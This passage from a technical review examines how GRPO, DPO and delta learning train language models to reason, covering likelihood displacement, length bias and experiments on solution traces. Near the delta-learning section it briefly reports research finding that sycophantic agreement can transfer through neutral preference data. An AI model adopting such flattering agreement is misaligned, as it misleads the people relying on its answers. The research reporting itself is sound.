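| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

The GSM8K results are close, but "similar on the easier task" is a fairer summary of the overall results than "equivalent". GSM8K is a weak test here. One of the larger models in the study, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 0.07% before training and 82.4% after GRPO, yet *DeepSeekMath* had reported 82.9% for that model before any reinforcement learning. Most likely the model was failing to put its answers in the form the checker expected, and training mainly taught it that form, which almost any method could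 do. Training only to make wrong answers less likely brought the smallest Qwen model to 55.3% on GSM8K, but that model solved nothing on Countdown, the harder test. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On harder problems from MATH, filtered fine-tuning led by 15 points, 49.4 to 34.0, with the Llama 3B models trained on GSM8K.

The algebra is sound, given the simplifications, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. Fine-tuning on fresh samples, with positive weights for successes and negative weights for failures, is also the plain policy gradient, which researchers have called reinforcement learning since 1992. The relevant finding is that no single GRPO update contains any information about which step went wrong.

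The two assumptions don't carry equal weight, either. Rafailov and colleagues also take the state to be the text so far, and their one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions depends on it. A list of the moves in a chess game is likewise nothing but the actions taken so far, and some moves still lose the game while others don't. So the even spreading of the reward has to carry the argument, and the methods differ on that:

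| Method | State is only the text so far | Judgement comes only at the end | Same coefficient for every token in a response | Trains on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in RLHF | yes | yes, apart from the KL charges | no, the value function varies it | yes |
| GRPO with one score per response | yes | yes | yes, before clipping and any KL term | yes |
| GRPO with step scores | yes | no | no | yes |
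| DPO in its standard form | yes | yes, as a comparison | yes | no |

The reduction therefore applies to the common form of GRPO but not to PPO. In Samineni and colleagues' runs, PPO scored within two points of the other methods, but only on GSM8K. DPO also has uniform coefficients, but it compares pairs of responses, keeps a reference model in its loss and trains on a fixed dataset.

Sampling fresh responses can undo much of the harm of even spreading. Suppose that after "48" the policy writes "108" nine times in ten and "118" once in ten. Both lead to wrong answers of the same length, so GRPO gives both tokens the same average coefficient, say −1. When the policy writes "108", the push on the raw score of "108" is −1 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.1. When it writes "118", pushing that token down raises the raw score of "108" by 0.9. The average push on "108" is therefore 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.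 Over many samples, the push against "48" remains, because "42" leads to better results. With fresh responses, even spreading makes the signal for each token very noisy, but it doesn't systematically penalize the wrong token. A fixed set of DPO pairs doesn't ensure this cancellation. If the set contains "108" after "48" and never "118", nothing offsets the push against "108".

GRPO's division by length does systematically weaken the penalty per token on long wrong answers. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer gets −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long and about −0.0014 if it is 400 tokens long. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Samineni and colleagues followed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and found that its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while its correct answers grew only slightly. Neither kind grew under filtered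 fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The researchers conclude that this side effect is the main cause of the lengthening traces that DeepSeek-R1's developers read as a sign of reflection and self-checking. A result from one small model on one puzzle can't establish that for DeepSeek-R1, but it does show that longer traces are poor evidence of better-organised reasoning. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* avoids the effect by dividing by the total length of the group, so that long and short failures get the same penalty per token, whereas *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* still divides by the length of each response.

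## How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Developers use DPO to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, but often both become less likely. The loss still improves because the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses, which the labeller may never have seen. Displacement is a problem for the view that preference training works by making good steps more common, because a preference for a correct step can make that step rarer.

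### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios (their implicit rewards divided by $\beta$). Suppose the preferred response becomes $e^2$ (about 7) times more likely and the rejected one $e^2$ times less likely. The log-ratios are then 2 and −2, a difference of 4. If the preferred response instead becomes $e^2$ times less likely and the rejected one $e^6$ (about 400) times less likely, the log-ratios are −2 and −6. The difference is still 4, so the loss is the same.

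*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, was trained for 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. This counts as success under the DPO loss because the gap between the two averages grew from 12 to 129.

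The KL penalty in the RLHF objective, from which DPO derives, does not necessarily prevent this. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response has $t$ times its reference probability, it contributes $t \log t$ to the KL divergence, weighted by its reference probability. This contribution is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 37% of the reference probability. Lowering some responses to that level makes others more likely, and the weaker penalty ignores that increase when it falls outside the dataset, while the full penalty counts it. The best policies under the weaker objective therefore cut every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside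 the dataset has a reward at least as high. That condition nearly always holds, because the data has two responses per prompt and there are vastly more outside it. The theorem covers optimal solutions but not the path that training takes, so it shows that the loss allows displacement but not that displacement must happen.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "total 102". Displacement is benign if the model starts to write "the total is 102" instead, but catastrophic if it starts to write "total 112". The probability of the preferred response falls in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the displacement is harmful.

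### A three-token example

The last step of the network shows how a preference between two tokens can raise a third. By that point the network has turned the text so far into a vector, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of its own, and the token's raw score is the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the hidden state starts at (1, 0):

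| Token | Output vector | Score at (1, 0) | Probability | Score at (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.468 | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| Rejected | (2, −0.1) | 2 | 0.468 | 1.8 | 0.014 |
| Third | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.063 | 6 | 0.964 |

DPO's gradient moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected output vectors, which is (0, 0.2). The large first coordinate that the two tokens share cancels, so the hidden state moves only along the second axis. The third token's output vector points in that direction, and its score rises thirty times as fast as the preferred token's.

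The preferred and rejected tokens start out equally likely. When the hidden state reaches (1, 2), the preferred token is $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ times as likely as the rejected one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has improved slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673. But the preferred token's probability has fallen from 0.47 to 0.02, and the third token now has most of the probability.

The example keeps the output vectors fixed. If training also changes them, with the same step size, the preferred token's vector moves toward the hidden state, which raises the token's probability. By the formula Razin and colleagues derive, this effect is at first more than fifty times as strong as the one lowering the probability, so the preferred token starts by becoming more likely. In a real network, many layers of weights affect how the hidden state moves, and other training examples change the same output vectors. The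 example therefore proves that displacement can happen, but finding out how often it does requires experiments.

### Single-token experiments

Razin and colleagues ran the simplest possible version on real models. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed, and the answer was a single token. After a brief round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. These are some of the results, averaged over ten prompts, with the preferred token's probability at its lowest point during training:

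| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

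A variant is a different token for the same word, with different capitalization or a space in front. Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 was therefore harmless. Harm occurs with pairs that have similar meanings. The output vectors for "No" and "Never" share a direction that represents disagreement. That direction largely cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, and what remains can point toward "Yes".

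Displacement occurred even when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a single prompt, so it does not require limited model capacity or competition among many examples, the causes proposed in earlier papers. It also occurred in base models that skipped SFT, the stage Rafailov and colleagues had blamed.

### Similar responses and lost refusals

Longer responses have a hidden state at every token. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred response's tokens, and $H^-$ for the same sum over the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

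$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The score is near zero when the two sums are almost equal and strongly negative when they point in different directions. A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the likelihood of the preferred responses, in all three models. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops. The CHES score also rises when the rejected response is longer, so it partly measures length.

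In the same paper, the researchers used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models refused fewer. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked which ones were refusals. The researchers labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. The drops on held-out requests were similar. The training data contained nothing that favoured helpfulness over safety, so a trade-off between the two can't explain the result.

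### Displacement on held-out data

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, checked whether displacement extends to responses outside the training set. After they trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, both the preferred and the rejected responses in the test split became less likely on average. Many pairs in this dataset are nearly identical. In one, the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected response is the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a".

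DPO-Shift modifies the DPO loss by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the push to make that response less likely. On the preferred responses in the test split, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with a multiplier of 0.95. Perplexity is the inverse of a typical token's probability, so a typical token had a probability of about 5% after DPO and 22% after DPO-Shift.

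This large difference hardly affected chat quality. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 before preference training, 6.51 after DPO and 6.44 after DPO-Shift with the same multiplier of 0.95. DPO improved the model's own answers even though it made the reference-quality answers much less likely. Most displacement is probably harmless in chat, where many different answers are acceptable.

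### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the push against the rejected response. When training lowers one token's raw score, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third with a coefficient of 1. The scores change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though the update didn't target it. They call this the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when people or other models wrote the responses.

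They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses. All of these became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of rejected responses fell faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although neither was in the training data, so training on one text also affects similar texts. To find out where the probability went, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63, as probability concentrated on the tokens the model already ranked highest, whether they were good or bad.

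Squeezing can't be the whole explanation, though. If the second token in the example is the preferred one, DPO also pushes it up, which changes the three scores by −0.90, +0.91 and −0.01. Together, the two pushes change the scores by 0, +1 and −1, which raises the preferred token's probability from 0.09 to 0.21. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for single-token responses with fixed hidden states, the preferred response never becomes less likely. In longer responses, the two pushes mostly affect predictions that follow different text, so they may not offset each other as well.

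### Why worked solutions are exposed

The two solutions to 17 × 6 first differ at "42" and "48". Both are two-digit multiples of 6, so their output vectors are probably similar, like those of the first two tokens in the example. The word "total" then follows almost the same text in both solutions, and DPO pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) found in controlled settings that training on pairs that differ by only a few edits can cause displacement. But edit counts did not predict displacement on general chat data, which suggests that the cause is similar hidden states, which near-identical solutions usually have.

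This creates a conflict with credit assignment, because the pairs that best isolate a step are also among the most likely to cause displacement.

Several papers from 2024 reported that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Razin and colleagues count this as catastrophic displacement, because so few responses to such problems are correct that almost any shift in probability must favor a wrong one. That is a fair description of a single-token answer such as "42", but too strong for a whole solution, which a model can word in many ways. A 200-token solution becomes a thousand times less likely if each token loses 3.4% of its probability, yet the model may still reach the correct answer more often than before. The damage is also avoidable, since Olmo 3 Think improved at competition mathematics after DPO.

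A similar effect appears in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight responses to a question, made a single GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed, and reset the model before the next question. For some questions, the correct responses became barely more likely or even less likely. The wrong responses to these questions were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong response equally, so it also penalized good steps that these responses shared with correct ones. With only one update on eight responses, these misplaced penalties had little chance to average out.

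*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same problem in models learning to use a search engine. The damage came partly from right and wrong attempts that were nearly identical, and partly from long, improbable stretches of nonsense, whose many penalised tokens could dominate the update.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In the three-token example, any $\alpha$ above 0.0065 makes the hidden state (1, 2) worse than the starting point. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method for training on solutions to problems, uses such a term. Adding the term also prevented the drop in the refusal experiment. However, it trains the model toward the exact text of the preferred response, so if a preferred solution reached the right answer through a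 wrong step, the term makes that step more likely too.

*Smaug* instead adds a penalty to the loss only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. This interferes less with DPO, but developers have to choose the strength of the penalty, and a correct solution that was rare to begin with can stay rare.

DPO-Shift makes the model somewhat worse at ranking the two responses. With a multiplier of 0.5, preferred responses became much more likely, but Llama's MT-Bench score fell to 6.12, compared with 6.74 for the best fixed multiplier, 0.9. Yang and colleagues also tried 1.05, which strengthens the push against the rejected response by only 5%, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

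When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong responses and trained only on correct ones, average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. They got better results by reducing the penalty on the tokens in wrong responses that most lowered the probability of correct responses. These tokens often matched key steps in the correct solutions.

Filtering the data raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. But Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the benefit disappeared when they kept more than 15%. For reasoning, such a filter would tend to remove pairs whose answers differ in a single step.

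Ren and Sutherland propose SFT on both the preferred and the rejected response before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when DPO pushes it down. The model gets worse at first, because it has also learned to write rejected responses. With ChatGPT as judge, it won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained model before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO.

On-policy training, in which the policy writes its own responses, also avoids pushing down improbable text, but it requires generating and judging new responses. But it doesn't make the two responses less alike, so similarity can still be a problem, as in the refusal experiment, where the models had written their own pairs, and in GRPO, which is also on-policy.

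### Evidence from 2026

The problem persists in recent work. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and tracked the probability of each preferred summary over four epochs of DPO. Of the summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons with the original model after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

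Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. In effect, $\beta$ doubles for a response whose probability has halved. Preferred summaries still became less likely, but by less than with DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell at first kept falling. The win rate stayed at about 51% through all four epochs, so SquaredPO prevented the decline in win rate but did not make the model noticeably better than before training. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to avoid displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

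Displacement also affects models that take images as input. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly under DPO and then declined. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions of high curvature in the loss, and changes the optimiser to counter the effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

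These papers all propose a fix, so the researchers had a reason to pick settings where ordinary DPO does badly. Four epochs on one dataset is a long run, and Yang and colleagues trained for only one epoch. It is harder to say how much displacement matters in a large reasoning model trained on carefully chosen pairs, because benchmark scores like those for Olmo 3 Think don't measure changes in the preferred solutions' probabilities.

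## What models learn from comparing whole solutions

The second premise of the case against preference training is that no step receives credit or blame, because the label applies to a whole response. The label does apply to the whole response. If the claim about steps is also right, training on labelled solutions should teach a model nothing about the steps that lead to an answer. The equations don't settle whether this is true. DPO's first update gives every token after the branch the same coefficient, but over many suitable pairs DPO can learn to penalize one wrong step. Since 2024, researchers have tested the prediction by training models on pairs of complete solutions.

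### Pairing right answers with wrong ones

Early uses of DPO improved chat but did little for reasoning benchmarks. Pang, Yuan and colleagues changed both the pairs and the loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They started from Llama-2-70B-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program compared each final answer with the known one, ignoring the steps. The researchers then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a preferred solution that reached the right answer and a rejected one that didn't. After training on these pairs, the model wrote new solutions to the same problems, and the process repeated. The loss was the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the preferred solution, with the SFT term divided by the solution's length.

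These are percentages of test questions answered correctly, including those from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the SFT term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

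SFT on the preferred solutions teaches the model what it can learn by copying, including the format that the checker expects. Adding the wrong solutions as a contrast raised the GSM8K score by another 8 points in one round, but the MATH score by only 0.9. Pang and colleagues also found that SFT on right solutions raised the probability of wrong ones by nearly as much as that of right ones. Right and wrong solutions share most of their wording, and copying the right ones doesn't train the model to tell them apart.

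DPO alone was worse than SFT on GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely during training, as in other cases of likelihood displacement, and the SFT term reversed this. Running SFT on the preferred solutions before DPO did not help. The resulting model scored 60.3 on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH.

The gains shrank with each round. On GSM8K the second round added 4.9 points and the fourth only 0.5. New solutions still helped more than extra pairs from the old ones, since doubling the pairs in the first round gave a score of 74.8 and running a second round gave 78.0. On ARC the model made fewer mistakes to learn from, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

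ARC questions have four options, so a guess is right a quarter of the time and some preferred solutions contain worthless reasoning. Suppose a model reasons validly in 60% of its attempts, always reaching the right answer, and guesses in the other 40%. Then 70% of attempts are right, and six in seven of those contain valid reasoning, while none of the wrong attempts do. Lucky guesses weaken the preference for valid reasoning, but they would reverse it only if bad reasoning reached the right answer more often than good reasoning did.

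### When the pairs contain no steps

Comparing training on responses with and without reasoning steps can show whether labels on whole responses teach a model about more than answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, using text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query in the database language SQL. Training sets for this task usually give a question and a correct query, with no steps between them.

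Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on a benchmark called Bird. They sampled queries from each model, ran them on the databases, and paired queries that returned the right records with queries that didn't. DPO on these pairs made six of the ten models worse, and the largest gain was 0.8 points. Other hyperparameters, an added SFT term and a different preference method all left the gains below 1.5 points.

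The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write traces of the steps from each question to its correct query, and repeated the procedure with solutions that contained such steps. The label still depended only on the records that the final query returned. This time DPO improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The traces alone didn't help. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4 with traces and 58.8 without, but after DPO it scored 61.9 with traces and 59.0 without. DPO also helped when a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote the example traces.

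The second premise implies the opposite. A trace adds many tokens to each response, and DPO applies a single preference label to all of them. If that label carried no information about steps, the extra tokens should have added only noise.

Some of the errors that DPO corrected more often with traces involve several steps. For example, to combine two tables that have no column in common, a query has to go through a third table. With traces, DPO fixed 18 of 56 errors in joining tables, compared with 12 of 77 without them. The difference was smaller for hallucinations, where the query doesn't match what is in the database. DPO fixed 28 of 102 of these with traces and 14 of 59 without. These are small counts for a single model, and they leave out any new errors that DPO introduced.

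Displacement may also explain part of the result. Two queries for the same question can differ in a single column name, and such similar pairs are prone to displacement, while two traces differ much more. Without traces, DPO made the Qwen model's queries 27% longer, and the share that the database could not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. The model's implicit reward for its own queries kept rising even as their accuracy fell. With traces, DPO lowered that share from 7.6% to 5.1%. Adding an SFT term usually reduces displacement but barely helped here, so displacement is probably not the whole explanation. The traces may still have helped partly by keeping DPO stable, as well as by giving it steps to improve.

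### Learning from the difference between two models

In both experiments, the label recorded whether an answer was right. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can work without that information. They propose that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, so the preferred response need not be better than what the model already writes.

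In the simplest experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it at about 6.

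Preferences between whole responses changed how the model laid out its text, even though no label mentioned headings. But DPO gave the model only a direction, with no point at which to stop, whereas SFT gave it a target. The direction also depends on how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones. If annotators dislike backtracking, training will discourage it whether or not it helps solve the problem.

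Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general quality. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, on pairs of responses. In each pair, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller one wrote the rejected response, and nobody judged the individual responses.

| Training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
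| None | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The original pairs used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. The GSM8K results support the hypothesis most clearly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves only 66.2% of those problems, yet training Tülu to prefer its solutions to those of an even weaker model raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. The MATH results are less clear, because all the models that wrote preferred responses were better than Tülu at MATH, so Tülu may simply have become more like them.

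The researchers also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a point drawn from a symmetric Gaussian distribution, and its correct label is 1 if $x$ lies on the positive side of a plane perpendicular to a direction $\theta^*$, and 0 otherwise. A better teacher and a worse one label points using directions of their own, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. Training makes the better teacher's label $y_c$ more likely and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ less likely. If all three directions have length 1, the average update is

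$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

A teacher's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. The component of the update along $\theta^*$ is proportional to the difference between the two teachers' cosines, so it is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are nearly always at right angles to the student's errors, so they do little harm if training stops early.

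The guarantee concerns only the direction of the change, so the improvement can be tiny. Suppose a student labels 79.5% of points correctly, and its two teachers label 60% and 53% correctly and make unrelated errors. Moving the student along $\theta_c - \theta_r$ by the best possible distance raises its accuracy to only 79.6%, and moving it ten times as far lowers its accuracy to about 75%. When the teachers make mostly the same errors, those errors cancel in the subtraction and the student can gain much more. That may be one reason to take both responses from the same family of models, as Geng and colleagues did.

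Training a model on pairs of responses that differ in quality doesn't always improve it. Across 21 combinations of Qwen 2.5 models, larger differences gave better results up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then the gains levelled off. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models. Both responses in these pairs became less likely during training, and since both were better than Tülu could write, the model probably lost good behaviour.

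The Olmo 3 Think models had this kind of training before RLVR. For the DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues paired traces from Qwen3 32B, labelled as preferred, with traces from Qwen3 0.6B, labelled as rejected. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in a blog post that the team settled on a method very similar to the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM 3. SFT on the 32B traces lowered the model's score on every test, presumably because it had already trained on better ones, but DPO on the pairs improved mathematics and programming. The gains on AIME and ZebraLogic after the DPO stage therefore came from labels that recorded only which model had written each trace.

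The method doesn't transfer to every model. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised the average score of the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.17 points, compared with 3.18 points for a more varied set of preference pairs. The difference between two models can also include habits that nobody meant to teach, such as sycophantic agreement (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

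### What the difference consists of

Two traces from different models can differ in correctness, planning, logic, length and much else. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these differences a reasoning model learns from. They trained Nemotron-8B, which already solved 91% of MATH-500, on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems.

They first confirmed that delta learning works on reasoning traces. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer traces from s1-7B over those from s1-3B, two weaker reasoning models, improved it about as much as training on pairs of DeepSeek-R1 traces with checked answers. SFT on the s1-7B traces made Nemotron-8B worse. They then kept the rejected traces from s1-3B but took the preferred ones from increasingly strong models. This made little difference in mathematics, but scores on science and programming tests rose steadily,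 even though all the training problems were mathematical.

To test whether correct answers drive the gains, Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems and grouped the solutions into four sets of preference pairs. In the first set, the preferred solution had the right answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer, as in Pang and colleagues' work. In the second, this was reversed. In the third, both answers were right, and in the fourth, both were wrong.

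Nemotron-8B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks was about 71.1% before training, and all four sets raised it, even wrong over right. Right over wrong gave the highest score, 73.0%, and wrong over wrong the lowest, 71.9%. On science and other technical questions, the scores were 57.3% for right over wrong, 57.1% for wrong over wrong, 56.7% for right over right and 56.6% for wrong over right.

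Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in whether the answer is right. This is hard to accept without more evidence, given the result of training the model to prefer solutions with wrong answers over solutions with right ones. Solutions with wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average than the same model's correct solutions. If the model were learning from the quality of the reasoning, training it to prefer the wrong ones should have made it worse, as reversing the pairs did in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

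All four sets may instead have improved Nemotron-8B for reasons that have little to do with the labels. DPO often makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, which can raise benchmark scores by itself. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, and choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to produce a small gain even when training has no effect. Training on pairs with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels.

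The best and worst sets were only 1.1 points apart when averaged over seven benchmarks. A single run on the 500 problems of MATH-500 has a standard error of about 1.3 points at this level of accuracy, though averaging over the benchmarks reduces the noise. The experiment is good evidence that some gain is possible without right answers, but it reveals little about what the gain does require.

In the last part of the study, Lee and colleagues looked at the traces themselves. They had another model, GPT-OSS-120b, grade them from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

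- factuality: the trace uses the values and conditions given in the problem;
- strategy coherence: the overall plan suits the problem;
- step coherence: each step follows logically from the one before;
- computational precision: the trace has no errors in arithmetic or signs;
- signal-to-noise ratio: the trace has little repetition or digression.

For each quality, the researchers trained only on the pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces whose grades differed most. With 1,000 pairs, scores rose by up to 2.3 points on the harder mathematics benchmarks. With 5,000 pairs, scores came within 0.65 points of the 60% that the full set of 16,500 pairs gave. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion, giving the best or nearly the best results across most tests and sizes.

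This suggests that the model learns from pairs in which one trace is coherent and the other isn't. But at 1,000 pairs, choosing by step coherence and choosing by strategy coherence picked 87% of the same pairs, so the two runs could hardly have produced very different results. Lee and colleagues also report no run on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. If the benefit of DPO levels off after a few thousand pairs of any kind, the selection may have added little. The grades come from a language model, which might rate a fluent trace as coherent when it isn't. All the training used a single base model.

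### Structure and content in copied traces

SFT offers a more direct test, because researchers can damage the traces in specific ways and see what the model still learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with altered copies. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

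| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

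The results support the claim that structure matters more than content, which is weaker than the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't. The model tolerated a lot of false arithmetic, but it scored only 2.7 when none of the arithmetic was true. It was much more sensitive to the order and connection of the steps. After training on shuffled traces, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

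False digits probably did so little damage because Qwen2.5-32B could already do arithmetic and needed the traces mainly to learn how to structure a long solution. This result doesn't carry over directly to preference training, where the model also learns from comparing the preferred trace with a rejected one.

Wrong digits do affect what a model learns when they are the only difference between two responses. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) took single steps from correct GSM8K solutions and made a rejected version of each by replacing its digits at random. DPO on these pairs raised Falcon2-11B's GSM8K score from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9%. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems that the model had not trained on, the score rose from 30.7% to 35.0%. Because the pairs compared single steps, these results don't show that a model would learn the same thing from complete solutions.

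### Organisation or validity

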